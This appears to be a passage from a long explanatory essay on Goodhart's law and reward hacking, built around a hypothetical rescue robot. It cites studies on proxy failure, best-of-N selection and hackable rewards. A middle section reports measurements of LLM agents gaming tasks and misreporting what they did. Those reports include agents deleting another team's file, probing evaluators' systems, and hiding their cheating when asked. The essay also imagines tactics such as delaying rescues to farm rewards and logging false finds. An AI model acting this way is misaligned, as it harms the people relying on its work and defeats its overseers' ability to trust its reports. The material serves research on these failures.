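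In a change of regime, the relation between the proxy and the goal changes beyond some point, so a formula that is exactly right for ordinary cases can fail. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the goal equals the proxy plus one constant up to a threshold, and the proxy plus a different constant above it. One of their examples is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Above that speed, a given reading goes with more damage than you would expect from the earlier data.

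For a rescue robot, the threshold could be the point at which finds outrun the crews. Suppose the example building has one crew, each person takes six hours to free, and trapped people survive for only 24 hours. The crew can then save four people. If *T* is the number of trapped people the robot finds,

lives saved = *T* when *T* is 4 or less, and 4 when *T* is more than 4

Finding each of the first four trapped people saves a life. Finding the fifth and sixth adds to the count but saves nobody, so searching the west wing would save four people instead of six. That is still better than the two in the east wing, but once the robot has found four people, a seventh hour of searching might do less good than an hour spent helping the crew.

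Extra finds can still help past this point, because they can give the crew a choice of whom to free first. Suppose the six people in the west wing would take 10, 8, 5, 5, 4 and 4 hours to free, and the robot finds them in that order. A crew that digs in the same order saves three people in 24 hours. A crew that starts with the quickest digs saves four, but only if the robot has found at least one of the last two people and has reported how deep each person lies. When crews are scarce, details such as depth can help more than another find, even though the robot isn't rewarded for reporting them.

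The two forms need different remedies. Designers could discover their mistake about the east wing by collecting more varied data, since a few searches of crowded surfaces would show many finds and few lives saved. But data from small disasters with plenty of crews cannot show where the crews run out, so designers would have to learn that from the rescue service.

### Adding robots to a simulated rescue

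Dimša and colleagues measured how rescues change as a team of robots grows, though their experiment does not isolate the effect of a shortage of crews. They simulated fires on 100 maps, each a grid of 45 by 45 cells with ten victims who could move, and ran every map with 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 robots. Each robot could search and lead people to the exit. Victims followed a robot only if they trusted it enough, and each run lasted at most 300 steps.

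Adding robots brought ever fewer extra rescues. The team fitted this curve to the results, where *R* is the number of robots:

people rescued = 1.899 + 0.440*R* − 0.031*R*²

| Robots added | Extra people rescued per run, from the curve |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.76 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.51 |
| 4 to 6 | 0.26 |
| 6 to 8 | 0.01 |

The near-zero gain from the last pair of robots partly reflects the choice of curve, since a curve of this shape has to peak somewhere and this one peaks at about seven robots. The earlier decline in gains is better supported, as the average number of people rescued rose only from 3.08 with four robots to 3.35 with six.

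In the runs without robots, about 1.9 people reach the exit by themselves, as read from the curve. A real disaster provides no such estimate of what would have happened anyway. With four robots, 3.08 people are rescued, so the robots deserve credit for only about 1.2 of those rescues. A reward for each person who got out would have credited the robots with all 3.08.

Every added robot could both search and rescue, so the falling returns cannot be due to extra searchers finding more people than a fixed number of rescuers could handle. The robots had not run out of people to help either, since with four robots almost five of the ten victims were still inside and alive when the average run ended. The way the robots guided people made a larger difference. Four robots that approached a victim first, and led the way only after the gap between them had been shrinking, rescued 3.08 people per run,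 while four that always led from the start rescued 2.34. The gain of 0.74 is nearly three times what the curve predicts from doubling the team from four robots to eight. It would not appear in a count of people found.

### Rewards that omit something valuable

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result about rewards that cover only some of what a designer cares about. Their model describes the world by *L* features, each of which the designer would like more of. It makes three main assumptions:

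- All the features draw on a shared limit, so past some point the robot can raise one only by lowering another.
- The reward depends on fewer than *L* of the features, and it rises whenever one of those rises.
- The robot keeps improving its reward until it gets as close as possible to the highest value the limit allows.

If the robot settles into a final state, every feature missing from the reward ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, free some of the shared resource, and use it to raise a rewarded feature. That would increase its reward, so the robot would not yet have settled.

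This need not be a disaster, because the omitted feature's minimum may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give two conditions under which the designer is certain to end up badly off. The first, loosely, is that any change to the world, taken far enough, becomes impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if each feature brings less and less extra benefit for the resources it uses, along with some technical conditions. The second is that at least one omitted feature can fall far enough for the level of satisfaction in question. When both conditions hold, full optimisation leaves the designer below that level, however low it is.

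A rescue robot with ten hours of battery shows how the shared limit produces the effect. Suppose it spends *x* hours raising its count and the other 10 − *x* hours on careful work, such as pinpointing people and marking empty rooms. Both bring diminishing returns, and the value of the search is

√*x* + √(10 − *x*)

With one hour spent on finds, the value is 1 + 3, or 4. As the robot shifts more time to finds, the value rises to 4.47 at five hours and then falls to 3.16 at ten, when no careful work remains, while the reward keeps rising. A designer who saw only the first few hours move to finds would see the count and the value rise together and might conclude that the reward was sound. If careful work had its own battery, raising the count would not reduce that work, and the problem would disappear.

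Real searches share resources in this way. The robot's time and battery and the crews' hours are limited, and the designers care about much more than finds. But real searches also differ from the theorem's setting, and most of the differences make the outcome less extreme. A search ends after hours or days, the example building holds only 26 living people to find, and trained policies are far from fully optimised. Careful work cannot take less than zero hours, so the value in the battery example never falls below 3.16. A robot can lower the value further by disturbing rubble, but the harm it can do that way is also limited. Looking for people also serves some of the values the count omits, since a robot that searches for people in a room learns something about whether the room is empty.

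The starting point also matters, because the robot in the model can make the world worse than it was at the start. A search that would not otherwise happen starts with nobody saved, so even the robot that goes east saves two more people than having no robot would. The four lives it fails to save are a loss compared with a better search. It would be worse than no robot only if it caused harm or took up time that crews would have used better.

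The model assumes that more of any rewarded feature is good in itself, but finding someone who was about to walk out has almost no value. It also leaves out false finds.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes can help. If the robot leaves every feature omitted from its reward unchanged, and the reward matches the designer's preferences about the rest, any gain in reward is a real gain. This is hard to arrange, because the designer would have to protect things nobody has listed. Alternatively, a person can keep revising the reward so that it always covers the features that currently bring the most benefit for the resources they use. A rescue operator might reward all finds at first, then only those deep inside the rubble once the surface is clear. This is guaranteed to help only if the robot wastes no resources and changes the situation slowly enough for the operator to keep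 up. If the robot might waste resources, the only policy certain to avoid a loss in their model is to switch it off immediately.

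## Causing emergencies and altering the record

A robot that can change how many people need finding, or alter the record of its finds, has more ways to raise its find count than the robots in the examples so far, which could do neither. Some of these ways would leave people worse off than if nobody had sent a robot.

### Three ways to break the link

In causal Goodhart, acting to raise a proxy breaks its causal link to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant diagram three versions, with arrows from causes to effects. In all three, the person using the measure is the one who acts, so we will assume for now that the designers act and the robot only searches.

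The designers may act on a shared cause of the count and the goal:

find count ← hours of search → lives saved

Suppose past searches lasted six hours on average, with a standard deviation of three hours. Each extra hour adds an average of two finds and 0.5 lives saved. Luck also varies the two totals, with standard deviations of three finds and one life. Most finds are of people on the surface, so for simplicity assume that the number of finds and the number of lives saved are related only because longer searches raise both. The correlation between them is then 0.74, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

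The designers now make every search last ten hours. The average search brings 20 finds and saves 5 lives, up from 12 and 3, so the change helps. But with every search the same length, only luck makes one count higher than another, and the correlation between finds and lives saved falls to zero. A designer can then no longer use the highest count to tell which robot saves the most lives. Manheim and Garrabrant likewise note that acting on a shared cause need not make the outcome worse, but pushing further on the same measure can be counterproductive.

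The designers may instead act on an intermediate step. Manheim and Garrabrant put the goal at the start of this chain. Because a robot finds people before anyone saves them, the chain here starts with what a find should indicate, a living person who needs help:

person in need → signal → find count

Suppose an employer sews a radio beacon into every work jacket, the beacons switch on in a collapse, and the robot counts each signal as a find. It will count a jacket hanging in a cloakroom as well as one worn by a trapped woman. The beacons may still help, since some of the jackets have people in them, but the number of signals doesn't show how many people are in need.

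Finally, somebody can set the measure itself:

person in need → find count ← a decision to raise the figure

An agency could credit the robot with finding everyone on the building's visitor list once it has driven past their rooms. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher changing students' grades, which doesn't help them learn.

Manheim and Garrabrant think causal Goodhart can occur without a mistake about causes, because the action itself breaks the statistical link between the measure and the goal. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, traces every Goodhart problem to a misunderstanding of the causes or a failure to work out their consequences. On this view, if a link seems to break, the causal diagram had left something out, such as empty jackets. The accounts differ partly because Manheim and Garrabrant count any collapse of the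 link as a Goodhart effect, while Mateusz counts only results that disappoint the person who acted. If designers knew that ten-hour searches would make the count uninformative and stopped using it to compare robots, there would be a Goodhart effect by the first definition but not by the second.

### Pressing the barometer

A learning algorithm can make this kind of causal mistake on its own. Ashton's *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* presents a small simulated problem in which a dog in Scotland wants to go for a walk. High air pressure makes sunshine likely, and a barometer in the house shows the pressure correctly 90% of the time. The dog can also press a button that sets the barometer to "high", but this doesn't affect the weather. The dog earns 8 points for going out in the sun without a coat and 4 for wearing a coat in the rain. It loses 8 for wearing the wrong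 clothing and 1 each time it waits or presses the button.

Ashton trained two standard algorithms, DQN and A2C, ten times each. When the dog could see only the barometer and the current weather, DQN learned in all ten runs to press the button if the reading was low and then go out without a coat. A2C never did this. It learned to wait for a real high reading and earned 4.15 on average, compared with 2.05 for DQN. When the dog could also see the pressure itself, neither algorithm pressed the button.

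Ashton suspects that DQN failed because the past experiences it learns from did not include whether the dog had just pressed the button, so rewards that followed real high readings made faked ones look good too. The result comes from one toy problem with default settings, and Ashton suggests that letting the dog remember its earlier actions might fix the failure.

A rescue robot could make the same error if its lamp warmed a concrete slab and its heat sensor then detected the warmth. If a crew checked the slab and the robot lost reward for the false find, better learning could correct the mistake, as it could for the dog. But if the robot earned a reward for every warm spot it reported, warming slabs would increase its reward, and a better learning algorithm would lead it to warm more of them.

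### Rewards that create a conflicting aim

In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with different aims exploits the measure. Sometimes the agent had those aims from the start. For example, a robot manufacturer that knows a rescue service will buy the robot with the highest count can hold its demonstrations in buildings with crowded surfaces. Manheim and Garrabrant call it a *cobra effect* when the reward itself creates the conflict.

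The name "cobra effect" comes from a story about colonial India, where the British authorities supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras. Some people bred cobras to collect the reward, and there ended up being more cobras than before. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the history as "supposed", so it works better as an illustration than as evidence.

They write the effect of the reward as a sum:

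agent's goal with the reward = agent's earlier goal + the rewarded measure

The first term restrains most people. Someone who would like the cobra money may also dislike having snakes in the house or worry about getting caught. A policy trained from scratch has no earlier goal, so only the reward shapes it unless the designers add penalties for harm. But it can find such a scheme only by coming across it in training.

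Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cobra effects in which the agent changes the causes of the measure from those in which it only selects among existing options. The robot that went to the east wing for its 18 finds only selected, because everyone it found was already there. Breeding cobras and setting fires in order to put them out both change the causes.

In August 2017, Italian police accused 15 volunteer firefighters in southern Sicily of faking or causing emergencies for money. The volunteers, all from one squad at Santa Croce Camerina, near Ragusa, were paid only when they went out on a call. The rate was about €10 an hour, according to ANSA's *Volunteer firefighters accused of arson (2)* (2017). Polizia di Stato's *Operazione "Efesto"* alleges that members of the squad phoned in false emergencies, got friends and relatives to do so, or set fire to rubbish bins and land. The control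 room sent the nearest crew, so a fire near the station was likely to bring them work, and a bigger fire took longer to put out, which meant more paid hours.

The false calls were often about stray animals. According to the police, the squad did not have to account for any water on such calls, and nobody could prove that an animal had not wandered off. Because the squad was paid by the hour, both the false calls and the fires added to its income, but only the fires created new emergencies.

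The squad went out 120 times, compared with 40 for another squad. In May 2015 the fire service reported irregularities in the squad's paperwork, and investigators then compared phone records and put GPS trackers on vehicles. According to Polizia di Stato's statement *Ragusa*, the squad leader's car was at the sites of fires a few minutes before the emergency calls. Some volunteers in other squads had complained about the extra call-outs, while others wanted to join the squad.

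The police made these allegations before any trial, although they also say that nearly all the suspects admitted responsibility during questioning. The prosecutor asked for restrictive measures against all 15, but the judge put only the leader under house arrest, because the others' alleged offences dated from 2015 or earlier and the leader had allegedly continued.

### Keeping people to be found

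A robot can learn to exploit a supply that renews itself without a plan like the squad leader's. An early example is the boat-racing agent in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Players of the game CoastRunners are supposed to finish a race, but they score by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect racing ability. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets repeatedly, timing its turns to catch them as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

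For a rescue robot, the equivalent of a reappearing target is a person who earns the robot a new reward each time it reports them. Suppose the robot can return to a trapped woman every five minutes, and a crew would reach her an hour after receiving her exact position. The robot could earn about 12 more rewards before the crew arrives. If it sent a vague position that delayed the crew by two hours, it could earn another 24. The robot could learn to do this without knowing what a crew is, as long as it trained in a simulator where vague positions tended to lead to more finds.

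Current robots can drive back to a place and send an imprecise position. But they are unlikely to learn to delay help this way, because their training would have to reward finding the same person repeatedly and simulate crews that arrive sooner when reports are precise. Dimša and colleagues count each victim once, so a robot trained on their reward would gain nothing from delaying help.

Blocking other searchers also takes little ability. Suppose two robots enter the west wing, which has eight living people in it, and each robot is rewarded only for people it finds first. If they share the wing, they find four each. If one robot parks in the only entrance while it scans the nearest rooms, and keeps getting in the other's way after that, it might find six before its battery runs out while the other finds none. The blocking robot gains two finds, but the team's total falls from eight to six.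 A policy whose only actions are moving and waiting could learn to do this because waiting in doorways happened to increase its reward. Rewarding both robots for the team's total would remove the incentive in this example.

Making a collapse worse is much less plausible, but a smaller reward for finding people on the surface would give the robot an incentive to do it. If finding someone on the surface earns 0.2 and finding a trapped person earns 1, the robot would gain an extra 0.8 whenever someone on the surface became trapped before it reported them. To exploit this deliberately, it would need to shift heavy rubble, predict where the rubble would fall, and find the person alive afterwards. A small search robot has little strength for moving rubble, and it could not learn to predict where rubble would fall in a simulator that doesn't model this, like the one Dimša and colleagues used. Present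 robots are more likely to disturb rubble by accident.

A robot might also let an emergency get worse without touching anything. If the designers gave a larger reward for finding people in poor condition, because those people need help most, the robot could increase its reward by arriving late. It could learn to do this in a simulator where victims weaken over time, as they do in the one in *DC-Ada*. The designers could avoid this by basing the reward on each person's condition when the search began, if they knew it.

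### Changing what the record shows

Altering a record is easier than moving rubble, and people do it even when the work being recorded is real. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) examined targets in the English health service, including one for ambulance services to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes. If a service records its response times honestly, the number of calls at each time should decline fairly smoothly through the eight-minute mark. In some services' records, the number jumped just before eight minutes and dropped sharply after. Bevan and Hood report that inspectors found evidence that staff in a third of ambulance services had "corrected" times to bring them under eight minutes.

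Recording an ambulance's response time as 7 minutes 55 seconds when it took 8 minutes 20 seconds does not make the ambulance more useful. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this metric manipulation. The target's sharp cutoff also left a trace in the recorded times, and rewards for robots can have similar cutoffs. If a scoring program merges reports less than two metres apart, and a robot's reports of new people cluster just beyond two metres, the robot may be getting credit for the same people twice.

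A robot can also affect the record by controlling what a judge sees. Krakovna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. Its reward came from a model trained on people's judgements of its behaviour. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping the object, and people's approval strengthened this behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues note that further feedback can correct such a reward model, but only if the judges notice the trick.

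A rescue robot could learn something similar with the abilities it already has. Suppose it sends a photograph with each report and earns a reward if an operator accepts the report. A coat over a chair may look like a slumped man from one side but not the other. If the robot tries many viewpoints, it will learn to favor the ones that operators accept. This gives operators clearer photographs of real people, but it also produces false finds, such as coats, that have already passed a human check. The robot is far less likely to learn to arrange objects to resemble a person, because it would need an arm and would have to complete a long sequence of actions before earning any reward.

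The most direct way to alter the record is to change the tally or the program that calculates the reward, which Krakovna and colleagues call *reward tampering*. Designers usually assume that an agent cannot affect its reward function. This is true in a sealed simulator, but in the real world the reward function is stored on a computer, and a capable enough agent might gain access to it.

The robots described so far could not alter the record of how many people they found. The policy that Dimša and colleagues trained can only move or wait, so it cannot edit a file. A higher tally in the field also has no effect on a policy that has stopped learning. Such a policy would alter the tally only if its training had rewarded something similar. A planner could alter the tally without such training, but only if its model of the world included the tally as something its actions could change.

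Faults in a simulator are a more likely problem. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. If a programming error let a simulated rescue robot register victims through a wall, the robot might learn to search from the wrong side. It would then search badly in a real building, where the trick would fail.

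### How often current AI agents cheat

Agents built on large language models can alter a record in many more ways than these robots can, because they write reports, run programs and edit files. Researchers have measured how often these agents cheat when a task makes it possible.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of 20 models on ordinary tasks that an agent can complete by cheating. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives further results from the same test. Among the models were:

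| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The small differences in the table mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the top and bottom is far too large to be chance.

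Gray Swan's definition includes fooling a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. In one case Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Like the robot that blocks another searcher, the agent met its own target at the expense of someone else's work.

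The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it tested for cheating did cheat. The models had to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system, within set rules. Some searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked systems outside the task or probed the testing software for the answer. A configuration error made one task impossible, and the model attempting it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

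AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often, and concluded that training methods matter a great deal. When AISI asked the models what they had done, they did not reliably admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not a dependable check either, because it often left out the cheating. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models on tasks with shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found written reasoning more revealing. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the models wrote out a justification in 72% of the episodes of cheating, so someone who relied on the reasoning alone would still miss more than a quarter of them.

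These figures have almost no bearing on a rescue robot run by a small policy that can only move and wait, because such a policy cannot read its instructions, work out how someone will score it, or open a file. The percentages would not carry over to a robot controlled by a language model either, because the researchers chose tasks that offered opportunities to cheat, and a rescue would offer different ones. The figures also range from 0.8% to 62.8%, so a result for one model is a poor guide to another.

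The results are more relevant if a language model runs the mission, deciding where robots go, writing up their finds and keeping the log. It could then alter the record without any physical action. A model that would tamper with a software test to get a pass might also log a doubtful find as confirmed. The results are much weaker evidence about whether a model would delay help or endanger people, because it may have learned to treat those acts quite differently from taking a shortcut in a programming task.

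Agents working in teams can also pick up cheating from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Among agents that learned their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

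Robots running fixed policies do not copy each other's false reports. But if each robot had a language model writing its reports, and all of them could read a shared log, one false find could become an example for the rest. Marking it as rejected might not be enough, and the team may need to hide it from the other agents. A crew still needs to know which spots others have already checked, so the log would have to keep the location while hiding how the report was produced.

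## How the harm grows as the robot gets better at scoring

As a robot with a flawed reward gets better at scoring, its rescue work may improve, level off or get worse. A higher find count can go with more lives saved, though fewer than the count suggests. Beyond some point, raising the count further can stop helping, or lead to deaths that a lower-scoring robot would have prevented. The outcome depends largely on the errors in the count and on what the robot gives up to raise it.

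### Choosing the best of many search plans

Designers can vary optimisation pressure most easily when they choose from a list. Suppose a simulator scores *n* search plans and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. Each score is the plan's true value plus an error. The value and the error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Because the value and the error vary equally, half of the winner's score is real on average, by the formula for regressional Goodhart.

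| Plans compared | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

When the robot chooses from 1,000 plans instead of 10, the gap between the chosen plan's score and its value grows from 1.1 to 2.3, but it still ends up with a better plan than it would from the shorter list.

The best score rises more slowly as the designer compares more plans. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites the standard result that the highest of *n* draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 averages at most √(2 ln *n*), and gets close to this limit when *n* is large. Doubling the limit requires raising *n* to the fourth power, so a designer who had compared 1,000 plans would need to compare a trillion.

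### When a few errors are enormous

Now suppose the simulator has a bug. If the robot waits in certain doorways, the simulator counts the same person again at every step. One plan in 500 includes such a wait, which adds 10 to its score. These plans are otherwise no better or worse than the rest.

| Plans compared | Chance that the list includes a doorway plan | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
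| 10 | 2% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 18% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 86% | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 1.3 |

Because of its bonus, a doorway plan nearly always wins if there is one on the list, so comparing 1,000 plans gives a worse result than comparing 10. With 10,000 plans, about 20 are doorway plans, and the winner is usually one of the better of these, so the value partly recovers.

The recovery depends on every doorway adding the same amount. Some errors instead follow a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which extreme values are far more common than under the bell curve. In a power law, for example, doubling the size of an error makes it rarer by the same factor, however large it already is. Longer lists of plans then continue to include larger errors, and the highest-scoring plan is usually the one with the largest error.

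*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies how the outcome depends on the error's distribution. As with the search plans, the score in its model is the goal plus an independent error. The paper examines whether score and goal are still correlated among the options with the highest scores. In *weak* Goodhart, raising the score further does not help the goal, while in *strong* Goodhart it harms the goal.

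With normal errors, the correlation between score and true value shrinks towards zero very slowly. For the search plans, it is 0.71 across all plans and 0.25 among the top-scoring thousandth, where the average true value is still rising. If the goal has a maximum and the errors follow an exponential distribution, the expected goal rises and then levels off, however selective the designers are. With power-law errors, it rises, falls sharply, and ends up no better than if the designers had picked at random. At that point, only a huge error could explain such an extreme score, so the score contains almost no information about the plan.

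El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough limit for heavy-tailed errors. If ρ is the correlation between score and goal across all options, selecting a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. Designers should therefore keep at least about the top 48% when the correlation is 0.9, and about the top 14% when it is 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The search plans with normal errors have a correlation of only 0.71, yet choosing the best of 10,000 still helps. A high correlation is thus weak evidence that a score is safe to maximise unless designers also know how large its errors can get.

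How much the harm grows depends on how finds are counted. A single plan can add hundreds of false finds to the count only if the scoring has a flaw such as allowing unlimited repeats or accepting unchecked reports. If each person counts once, and only after somebody has confirmed the find, the count cannot go far above the number of people in the building.

### When the largest errors belong to the worst plans

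The doorway plans were as good as the others apart from their inflated scores. In practice, a robot that waits in a doorway is not searching, so waiting there both inflates its score and worsens its performance.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. They also redefine the outcomes by what happens to the goal as the score increases:

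| Outcome | As the score increases |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The score stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation falls to zero, but the goal still reaches its maximum |
| Weak | The expected goal stays below its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

The search plans with normal errors are a benign case. Independent power-law errors count as weak because the goal falls back to its average rather than its minimum.

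In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the goal is low. Maximising the score then drives the goal to its minimum. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster if the error's tail is lighter, because when huge errors are rarer, it takes an option with an even lower goal value to produce one. Designers therefore can't judge how bad the result will be from the thickness of the tail alone.

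Even normally distributed errors can do harm if they vary more for worse plans. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that as the list of options grows, the choice moves towards those with the most variable errors. If those are worse than average, the chosen option ends up worse than one picked at random.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate where the harm begins. They treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the two draw level at roughly

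*n* = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

Suppose a rescue robot's careful plans average 20 finds with a standard deviation of 2, and its careless ones average 14 with a standard deviation of 4. The formula gives exp(36/8), or about 90 plans. The top-scoring plan will probably be a careful one if the list is much shorter than that, and a careless one if it is much longer. But if the standard deviation for careless plans is 3 instead of 4, the number rises to about 66 million. A designer would have to know the spread of scores very accurately to use the result as a limit.

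Yano and colleagues propose a way to estimate the limit without knowing which answers are right. A program fits two bell curves to the scores and treats the group with the higher average as the right answers. This would fail for a rescue robot if careless plans had the higher average, which might happen if the robot lost no points for false finds.

Choosing the highest-scoring option from a list seems to rarely cause harm in practice, at least for language models. Gui and colleagues examined scoring models that pick the best of up to 32 answers, on tasks that included mathematics, science questions and code. Accuracy seldom fell as the list grew, and only in code generation. In a separate test with up to 256 answers to mathematics problems, accuracy did not clearly fall when the scoring models were given both the question and the answer. When the question was hidden, one scoring model was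 most accurate with 4 answers and about 6 percentage points less accurate with 256.

Ordinary tests of a scoring model can miss such a flaw because they average over all the options. The highest-scoring of 64 options comes from the top 1% of possible scores about half the time. In one simulation, the score had a ranking accuracy of 83% even though choosing from longer lists of options made the result worse.

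Choosing from a list is also a fairly mild way to optimise. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of rewards, choosing from a list avoids severe failures that training can produce even with a penalty for departing from a trusted policy. Training can keep adjusting the robot's policy towards whatever scores well, so the robot is not limited to the plans on a list.

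### Hackable rewards

A designer might hope for a simpler reward that is safe however the robot's policy changes. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines what this would require. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. They are *unhackable* if no change of policy does this.

By this definition, the find count is hackable in the building with thirty people, because the robot finds more people but saves fewer lives by searching the east wing than by searching the west wing.

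Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. Rewarding only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. The robot earns nothing for cleaning the kitchen, but no set of rooms earns more reward than another while being worth less. Rewarding only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less.

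A reward that ignores differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. Suppose a robot earns 1 per room, and the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. This reward is unhackable because any two rooms are worth more than the third. If the kitchen is worth 3, the robot earns more for the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than for the kitchen alone. A find count has the same flaw whenever one find matters more than two others combined.

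Even the safe examples are safe only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. A robot that acts partly at random could always clean the kitchen and clean the attic nine times in ten. If the reward counts only the attic and bedroom, this policy earns an average reward of 0.9 and has a true value of 1.9. Always cleaning only the attic earns a reward of 1 and has a true value of 1. The worse policy gets the higher reward, so the reward is hackable after all.

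Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. When every policy is allowed, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. This is because expected reward changes in proportion to how often the robot does each thing, so small changes in those frequencies can exploit any difference between the two rankings. Allowing only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't help. If only a finite list of policies is allowed, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, but designers still have to find it.

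Skalse and colleagues call this test "arguably too strict". A single pair of badly ranked policies makes a reward hackable, even if training would never produce them. The test also counts policies that do great good for little reward, which a robot is unlikely to discover while pursuing the reward. So the result means that designers can almost never rule out harm by looking at the reward alone, but it doesn't mean that harm is likely.

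*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict definition, in which a policy is reward hacking if optimising the proxy leaves it with a lower true reward than some base policy. If the base policy searches the example building evenly and saves 4 lives, a robot that goes to the east wing and saves only 2 is reward hacking.

### Why rescue can improve before it gets worse

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why the true reward often rises and then falls. They treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. All possible policies fill a shape with flat faces. The proxy reward and the true reward are each a direction in this space, and a policy gets more of a reward the further it lies in that reward's direction.

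In a two-dimensional version, a robot has ten hours of battery to split between searching the surface and searching deep in the rubble. Suppose an hour on the surface yields 3 finds and saves 0.1 lives on average, while an hour in the rubble yields 1 find and saves 0.3 lives. The untrained robot is clumsy, so it manages one useful hour of searching in each place and wastes the other eight.

| Stage of training | Surface hours | Deep hours | Finds | Lives saved |
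|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.4 |
| No time left to waste | 7 | 3 | 24 | 1.6 |
| Highest count | 10 | 0 | 30 | 1.0 |

At first, training can turn wasted time into useful searching, both on the surface and deep in the rubble. The fastest way to raise the count is to add three surface hours for every deep hour, which also saves lives. Once the robot wastes no time, its policy has reached a face of the shape. It can then find more people only by moving hours from deep searching to surface searching, and each hour moved adds 2 finds but saves 0.2 fewer lives.

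In general, if the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, following the proxy raises the true reward until the policy reaches a face. The path then turns to follow the face and may start to lead away from the true goal. The policy can reach many faces during a long training run, and each turn carries this risk. The risk is smaller when the angle is smaller. In the battery example, the angle is about 53 degrees.

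The fall requires only a limit on the robot's time and a reward that weights the two kinds of search in the wrong proportions. It happens in this example even without diminishing returns, since every hour of a given kind of search has the same value.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often the true reward rises and then falls as a proxy is optimised harder, using small simulated worlds that included grids, trees and random networks of states. They generated pairs of rewards at random, mixed each pair in different proportions to get proxies at various distances from the true reward, and varied how hard they optimised. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Because the rewards were random, this figure is not an estimate for rewards that people design. But it shows that the pattern can occur without a software bug or an unusual environment.

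### When to stop training

If the true reward rises before it falls, designers could stop the training in time. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for this. Let θ be the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop when

gain in proxy reward / distance the policy moves < sin θ × length of the proxy's direction

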